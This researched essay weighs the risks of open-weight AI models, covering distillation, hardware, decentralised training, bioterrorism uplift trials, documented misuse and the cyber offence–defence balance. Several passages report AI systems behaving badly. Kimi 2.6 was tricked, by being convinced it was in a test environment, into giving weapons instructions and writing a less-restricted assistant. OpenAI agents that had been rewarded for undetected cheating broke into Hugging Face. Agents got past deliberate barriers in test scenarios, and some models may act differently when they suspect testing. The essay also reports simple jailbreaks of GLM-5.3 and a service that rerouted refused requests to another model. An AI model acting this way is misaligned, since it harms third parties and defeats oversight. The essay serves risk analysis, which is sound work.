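Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers catch up. The stronger model's makers may have spent months finding out how to get good answers, and followers can skip much of that work. They still need a capable model of their own to train, and they cannot begin until they have access to the stronger one.

Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying from Claude would collect many good examples of programming but few of attacks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a model that is weaker overall might also fail first on the hardest tasks. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* says distillation clearly contributed but is nowhere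 near the full explanation, and notes that Kimi K3 was also much bigger than earlier open models.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. GLM-5.3 is a further reason for doubt, because a model that practises on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether an attack worked, can learn from its own successes without a teacher model. Filters on closed models may therefore slow the spread of dangerous skills, but they are unlikely to stop it.

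### Running a model of 2.8 trillion parameters

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published files take up about 1.56 terabytes, equal to the combined memory of almost a hundred 16-gigabyte gaming graphics cards. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla recommends 64 or more for serving many users.

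Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size but uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This reduces the computation for each word but not the memory requirement, because the computer must still hold all the parameters in memory. That requirement has also risen recently. Chen (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* that the largest leading Chinese models before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters.

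Most users can rent chips instead of buying them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. But the chips' owner can notice suspicious use and cut the customer off, so a terrorist group could more easily download Kimi K3 in secret than run thousands of copies of it undetected.

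Smaller models avoid this problem but are less capable. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model of any size scored three points below the closed leader, the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The four-month lag therefore applies to people with access to a data centre, and everyone else is further behind.

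In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the frontier by a year or less (*Open-weight models*). More recent scores fit that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship from the previous August, though five points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same week as Opus 4.1. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, so at four bits per parameter it takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. An enthusiast can therefore run a capable programming assistant at home that no company can switch off, but not a large workforce of frontier agents.

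### Training a better one

Training a model from scratch remains the biggest barrier, though followers need much less computing power than pioneers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, is 5 × 10²⁶, or almost 90 times as many. The two models have similar scores on Epoch's index.

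A holder can also start from someone else's finished model. Developers train a base model on vast amounts of text, then improve it by post-training, which includes practice on tasks and learning from examples of good answers. According to Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and the new model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting security flaws. Post-training on this scale still takes experts and a lot of chips, which would also limit any holder hoping to start a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

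### Training over the internet

Pooling chips over the internet might let people without a data centre train large models. In ordinary training, many copies of a model learn from different data and combine what they have learned after each small step, which requires very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods in which each copy trains alone for many steps before sharing its changes. This can cut the traffic by a factor of 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough. When the start-up Prime Intellect and its collaborators trained the model INTELLECT-1 this way, the copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

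Large companies already use several data centres for one training run, but a single company remains in charge. In decentralised training, people contribute their own chips and no central body coordinates the work. By mid-2025, the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. These models did worse on benchmarks than ordinary models of similar size, and Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters.

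Volunteers could probably assemble far more computing power than that. Folding@Home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Kryś and colleagues caution that training AI is very different work. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any method that works for volunteers.

The greater danger may be that governments lose the power to shut a model down. Even if a model's weights are public, a government can usually stop it from running at scale by finding the data centre and ordering its owner to turn the model off. A fully decentralised network would have no such owner. New computers could join without anyone's approval, the others would check their work with cryptographic proofs, and if the police seized some of them, the rest would keep running. No training system was fully decentralised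 by mid-2025, but developers were working on it, and on decentralised ways to run finished models.

Such a network could be dangerous without training a frontier model from scratch. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to suit slow connections particularly well. Volunteers could therefore download a strong open model and improve it together, after the company that published it had paid for the most expensive part of the work.

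### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders can use closed models to get ready before open models gain the same dangerous abilities. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to trusted organisations first. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as having similarly strong abilities, arrived in August. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers still got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, though CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. Finding a flaw also protects users only once it has been fixed and they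 have installed the fix.

The defenders' lead depends on how fast AI improves as well as how many months open models lag behind closed ones. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete by the time a human expert would need for them. Since 2024 that length had doubled every 5.7 months, and open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best closed models could thus handle tasks about twice as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks almost four times as long. But a hospital that needs a year to replace its old equipment would be no better prepared, because faster AI progress would not shorten that work.

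An attacker with money may not have to wait for open models to improve. Lyptus found that increasing GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million raised the length of task it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the rate of progress since 2024, models would take about ten months to improve that much. If open models benefit as much from extra tokens, an attacker who spends five times as much could match a newer closed model working on the smaller budget.

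The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. Moonshot has already removed hacking material from the training data of the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to kv.by. If the leading Chinese developers kept their next models closed, the lag could grow to a year or more without any change in the technology. That would give outside defenders more time to prepare only if they had access to the closed models.

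## What harm could a terrorist or a hobbyist do?

Suppose that one well-guarded holder of strong AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If 10,000 independent holders replace it, each a hundred times safer, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises to 63 per cent. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of holders and *p* is each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, here 0.01 per cent.

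Defences can change the result just as much. If police, filters, vaccines and other measures together stop 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk falls to about 1 per cent, the same as for the single holder. If they stop 90 per cent, it falls only to 9.5 per cent. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but only about one in 22,000 if the yearly risk is 63 per cent.

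These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The formula also assumes that holders act independently, which is not quite true. One attack may inspire others. If somebody finds a way round a defence that had worked against all holders and posts the method online, the risk could climb from 1 per cent back towards 63 per cent. Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. If nearly all the danger comes from a few dozen people, the risk depends mainly on whether those people become holders, and giving the technology to a ten-thousandth hospital adds almost nothing to it.

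### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gave this argument its general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because any inventive science student might have rediscovered it. Most people would never have used such a bomb, but a few would have, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. A few hundred such people could have destroyed a few hundred cities.

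Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

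The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could, in a year, make a disease that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Because one success is enough in the second case, the result would be a disaster even if *p* in the formula were tiny.

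AI makes weapons easier to build mainly by supplying expertise, but it cannot supply the kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium that an atomic bomb requires. Bostrom worries more about synthetic biology, where a discovery might let individuals kill hundreds of millions with readily available materials. If materials are easy to get and expertise is scarce, an AI that provides the expertise removes the main obstacle.

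Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the dangers of relying too much on governance. Those dangers matter because the remedies Bostrom considers include worldwide surveillance. For the choice between few and many holders of AI, though, it is enough to ask whether AI would soon let a small group do catastrophic damage, even if the hypothesis does not hold for technology in general.

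### Why biological terrorists have killed so few people

The historical record is fairly reassuring. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander observed that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. The list leaves out would-be attackers whom the authorities caught before they released anything.

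Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried harder than most terrorist groups to use biological and chemical weapons. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people. In the United States, letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who had training and access that few terrorists could get.

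But a median of zero is a poor guide to the worst attack, which is the one that matters if a disease can spread by itself. Aum failed despite its ambition. Bostrom notes that both Aum and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

Besides knowledge, a group planning an attack needs materials, somewhere to work, money and people with practical skills. It also has to keep its plan secret for months, and each new member might talk to the police. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, estimate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying how often people attempt attacks, how often the attempts succeed and how severe the successful ones are. They think AI will probably increase the first two, partly because it can give a lone attacker some of the help an accomplice would, without the risk of betrayal.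 They are less sure that it will increase severity, because somebody still has to do the physical work.

If AI doubled both the number of attempts and their success rate, the expected harm would quadruple but still be small, unless AI also let attackers use far deadlier weapons. The number of attempts can grow to much more than double once people know a method works. Kempkey and colleagues cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. They say human skill, not AI, has driven such transfers so far. The comparison with biology is loose, because cartels could buy drones in a shop.

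### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps with the physical work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

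AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which pieces of DNA and chemicals to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

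However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but so few people did that the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds almost two times in three. There were signs that AI helped a little. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. People with AI also learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

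The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police or join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways. Participants could work for only four hours a day, could not study at home and had only four hours of training in using AI. Of those with AI, 40 per cent never showed it a photograph of their work. The models are also more than a year old.

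Perhaps the most worrying result is that more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without AI, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Nine of the 153 novices, about 6 per cent, completed all three core tasks. If thousands of people tried, a success rate of 6 per cent would not be much protection, so protection would have to come from obstacles that the trial left out.

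AI helped far more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did even better by themselves, so the novices were not making full use of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

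Both studies used models from about the same time, so their results probably differ because knowing what to do is not the same as being able to do it. Researchers disagree about how much protection that difference offers. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that even models from 2024 could put much of the know-how into words and guide a motivated user through making a virus. The novices' struggles with similar work suggest that good instructions are not enough. But a trained biologist, who can already handle cells and spot a wrong answer, might get much more out of the same model. Wide access to strong AI may therefore raise the risk from the millions of people who know no biology less than it raises the risk from the much smaller number who know some.

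### What stronger models can do

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

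Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had reached the first threshold but not the second. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

Tests of how much AI helps people have given mixed results. In one trial, participants who used Mythos Preview to plan virology work averaged 4.3 critical failures per plan, against 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety assessment. The newer model clearly helped more, but plans with four critical failures are still bad. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous and uneven across the stages of an attack, whereas success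 at hacking rises steadily as models improve. It also notes that a model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus from a past pandemic, using either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an open-weight competitor. Beam's developers, who ran the trial, concluded that neither model gave novices material help. They also warned that the trial had few participants and one extreme result, and that its results were not statistically significant. The trial compared the models only with each other, so it cannot show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search.

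AI can also make specialised tools easier to use. Some biology programs for designing proteins are hard for non-specialists to operate. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) found that leading language models could reduce the expertise needed for significant parts of such work with viral proteins. The researchers have not yet measured how much this helps people with different levels of training.

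Outsiders have criticised how Anthropic applies its thresholds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the decision on the higher threshold rested mostly on tests run by people, which are hard for others to repeat, and asked for independent assessment. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model removes. This makes sense if many people have access, because a model that cannot replace a rare expert could still double the number of people able to do one difficult step.

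The thresholds were also designed for a company that can respond when a model crosses one. Anthropic blocks most biology research tasks in its public Fable models and lets vetted organisations apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such central control can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months. However, Anthropic could close the gap for everyone once it found the problem.

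Nobody can do the same for an open model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger weapons safeguards as a precaution, because the model had done better on its tests. By February 2026, the open model Qwen 3.5 Flash, which can run on a high-end gaming card, had about the same general score as Opus 4's immediate successor. Qwen may well be worse at biology, but if it is as good, anyone with such a card can now use, unfiltered, abilities that Anthropic would release only with filters.

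### Who has been misusing AI?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All the people were working scientists, several of them with links to states, and none of the cases involved a terrorist group. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. But Andrew Weber, an outside expert who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases chilling examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

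The cases show that safeguards help but have limits. One researcher spent weeks planning work on a dangerous strain of bird flu, but Anthropic's filters confined the conversation to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In a third case, a group ran a service that sent requests to a more permissive competitor whenever Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the operator was back within days.

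These cases include no terrorists, but that is only weak evidence that terrorists are not trying. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and it notes that skilled attackers hide their purpose. A group running an open model on its own computers would not appear in any company's records.

Hacking requires no laboratory, and AI has already increased the number of people who can carry out serious attacks. Anthropic found individuals running campaigns that would have needed several experts a year earlier, and concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. In one case, criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe, but they suggest that the number of capable attackers grows quickly when an AI can do the whole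 job by itself.

Progress is slower when the job involves physical objects. Anthropic also found a weapons group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude as software engineers for a guided rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the group, but by then it had built a simulation program that worked without Claude.

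### Hobbyists and harm without malice

Hobbyists do not want to hurt anyone, but there are far more of them than terrorists. If a million hobbyists each had one chance in 10 million per year of causing a catastrophe by accident, the yearly risk would be 9.5 per cent, the same as from a hundred terrorist groups with one chance in 1,000 each. These figures are also invented. The two groups call for different precautions, because a hobbyist will usually leave a sensible default setting alone, read a warning and report an accident, but a terrorist will do none of these things.

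Many hobbyists remove safeguards, often for harmless reasons. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because closed ones misclassified its questions as an attack and refused. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search on Hugging Face now finds more than 8,000 "abliterated" models, which users have modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Someone who downloads one because they find ordinary models too cautious also loses the refusals that might have stopped a serious mistake.

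Removing some safeguards can lead to the removal of others. The security firm Mindgard tricked an open model, Kimi 2.6, into ignoring its restrictions by convincing it that it was in a test environment. The model then gave instructions for dangerous weapons but still refused some requests that would cause direct harm. It went on to write instructions for an assistant with even fewer restrictions. The process took a week, and Moonshot, which made the model, had no way to see it. Mindgard provoked this behaviour deliberately, but a less careful user could let a similar model run without reading everything it wrote.

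A hobbyist could also give an agent a reckless goal, such as making as much money as possible by the end of the month. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how an agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. According to Breakthrough Journal, whose contributors are sceptical of most talk of AI catastrophe, OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. A hobbyist could easily set an impossible task in an insecure environment without safeguards, but few could afford that much computing power, which limits the damage a single hobbyist's agent could do.

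Better training can make such behaviour much rarer. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weak barriers, and in most of them an agent could complete the task only by getting past the barriers. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, Help Net Security reports. If 10,000 hobbyists each gave an agent one such task, at these rates Mythos 5 would get past the barriers 3,900 times and Mythos 5.2 would do so 310 times. The newest model also suspected more often that it was being tested, so it might behave worse in real use. A company can move all its customers to a safer model, but someone with an older open model may keep using it for years.

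Most such accidents would be small, because an agent that wipes its owner's files or runs up a huge bill harms only its owner. The exceptions are experiments that spread to other computers. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers. A design mistake made it copy itself far more often than he intended, and it disabled thousands of machines, a large share of the internet at the time. A hobbyist who told a modern agent to keep copies of itself running could make a similar mistake, and the agent, unlike Morris's program, could find new ways into other computers.

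Experts make mistakes of this kind too. In 1954 American scientists tested a nuclear bomb that they expected to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not contribute. Bostrom uses this example to argue that a technology can carry a hidden danger that nobody wants to unleash. If strong AI had many holders, more people would run experiments, and fewer of them would have a colleague to check their calculations.

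An accident with a living organism would be worse than one with software, because nobody can switch off or update an organism. For now, the difficulty of laboratory work provides some protection against both amateurs and terrorists. It protects less against accidents by trained researchers who work on dangerous viruses for good reasons, and these accidents could be as serious as an attack.

### Would a small disaster come first?

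Alexander thinks it would be better to wait for a small disaster than to ban open models now. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that governments hate to prepare for a threat but react strongly once it has hurt someone. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so someone who would have killed one person by sending anthrax by post might kill two. Governments would then panic and ban open models, long before anyone could wipe out a town. Hacking would also lead to a ban, by causing billions of dollars of damage.

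He does not apply this reasoning to a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its plans until it was sure of winning. For human misuse, he expects that a campaign for an early ban would fail and use up political influence that safety advocates need elsewhere. He also thinks that open models benefit people by letting them own their AI outright, and that supporters of open models deserve a chance to prove him wrong about the danger.

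Alexander himself thinks the best reply is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attacks between AI doubling their effectiveness and AI multiplying it by a thousand. He thinks it more likely that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that even if it did not, hacking would serve as a warning.

Alexander's reply is much stronger if progress is slow or attacks become common, because an attempt during the dangerous interval is then more likely to give warning. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every six months, the interval would last four and a half years. With one serious attempt every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in that time, and so no warning, would be about 11 per cent. If effectiveness doubled every month, the interval would last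 only nine months and the chance of no warning would be 69 per cent. If AI also made attempts ten times as frequent, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these rates.

It also assumes that attacks get worse gradually. Alexander notes that the classic weapons of bioterrorists, such as anthrax, do not scale, because each victim has to come into contact with the original material, whereas a contagious disease spreads from person to person. If AI helped a group switch from one kind to the other, the death toll could jump from a handful to millions. A series of failed anthrax attacks would then give little warning of this.

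Hacking wouldn't necessarily produce the right response either. After a wave of attacks, people might reasonably conclude that they needed better computer security, without considering biological threats. If the attackers had used an open model on their own machines, investigators might not even discover that AI was involved.

A ban would also come too late for the models already in circulation. It could stop companies from releasing better ones and force hosting companies to stop running the old ones for customers. But people who had already downloaded a model could keep it, and some could continue to improve it. Waiting for a warning is therefore reasonably safe only if the best open model at the time of the small disaster is still too weak to help cause a large one.

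## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

An AI that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is useful to both a criminal and the hospital. If both get the AI on the same day, the result depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the hospital can fix it. Supporters of open models generally expect defenders to benefit more than attackers.

The open letter that Microsoft and other companies released in July 2026 makes this claim in general terms. The signatories asked for models comparable to the attackers' and argued that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. They cited open-source software as proof that transparency can be safer than secrecy. Three days later, Nvidia launched an alliance that calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

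In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that wide access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

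The case for open-source software only partly carries over to AI models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing code helps defenders, because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and because news of a flaw prompts programmers to repair it. An army, by contrast, keeps the location of its land mines secret because outsiders have little to teach it. When a company publishes its own code, the people who learn of a flaw include those who can fix it. But publishing a model also gives strangers a tool for attacking other people's code, whose owners may not be looking for flaws.

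### How the balance shifts with effort

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Scholars often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same. For example, half a border wall is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value.

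They applied the idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten of them at random. On average, the defender finds one of the attacker's ten, which leaves nine zero days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 zero days on average. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. In general, if the attacker finds *A* of the *N* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of zero days is *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

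This simple model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them constantly.

The assumption that matters most in 2026 is that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share *f*, the number of flaws still open to the attacker becomes *A* × (1 − *fD*/*N*). With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

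| Flaws each side finds | Open to the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 80 per cent | If they fix 12 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 88 |

If defenders fix less than half of what they find, there is no turning point, and every improvement in the tools leaves the attacker better off. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related criticism that growing investment can favour defence only if organisations invest in defence, and many do not.

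In some kinds of conflict, greater spending by both sides may never start to favour the defender. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile, an average of two missiles will get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 20 will get through when 100 face 100. The defender can win by spending more only if every route of attack can be blocked. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this plausible for a program with a finite number of flaws but doubtful for missiles, and they left pathogens to later work.

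Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers does not depend on technology alone. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence, and that strategy and politics largely determine their effects, though it allows that biotechnology may be a partial exception. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests spending less time on whether attackers or defenders are ahead and more on what would shift the balance towards defence.

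### Twice as many recorded flaws

On 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 software flaws published since January. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports another count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that some of it comes from organisations expanding their cataloguing and adding old flaws to their records.

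Attackers have exploited only about 1.4 per cent of the recorded flaws, a share that has stayed roughly level through the year but is down from 2.7 per cent in late 2023, according to Garrity (2026) in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, also examined 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and saw evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. AI-found flaws therefore seem no more attractive to attackers than others.

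But a steady share of a doubled total means more exploited flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck identified 884 in all of 2025 and only 495 in the first half of 2026, so the monthly rate appears to have more than doubled since July. Better detection may explain part of the rise. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, catalogues date a flaw by when they list it, not by when attackers first used it. The scoreboard also does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because the number recorded grows whenever more organisations gain the right to file records. The US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise by late July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows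 database* (2026).

Attackers have become faster. Among flaws they exploited, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, organisations' median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches. A typical organisation still installs the fix before a typical attack starts. But this does little to protect against the 23 per cent of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication, though that share was down from 29 per cent the year before.

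Some equipment will never get a fix. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller whose manufacturer had stopped issuing updates in March. Someone tried to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American vulnerability database. Clubic reports that French investigators found controllers of the same make among the equipment compromised in the sabotage of refrigerators at some 700 supermarkets. France blames the sabotage on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but the attackers VulnCheck observed had no connection with that campaign. A supermarket with its own copy of a frontier model would still have to disconnect or replace the controller.

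### Project Glasswing and the queue for repairs

Large software companies have shown that defence can work well when the owner of the code searches for flaws first. Business Standard reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one July update to its Chrome browser, 401 of which it had found itself. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox after getting access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for trusted organisations. These successes support giving defenders strong models early, but they are weaker evidence for giving everyone the same models at once.

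The programme has gone less smoothly for open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and had recorded 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. VulnCheck counted 217 that maintainers had fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in the eight weeks before that date but marked only 15 more as fixed. At that pace, maintainers would need almost 50 years to deal with the reports they have already received.

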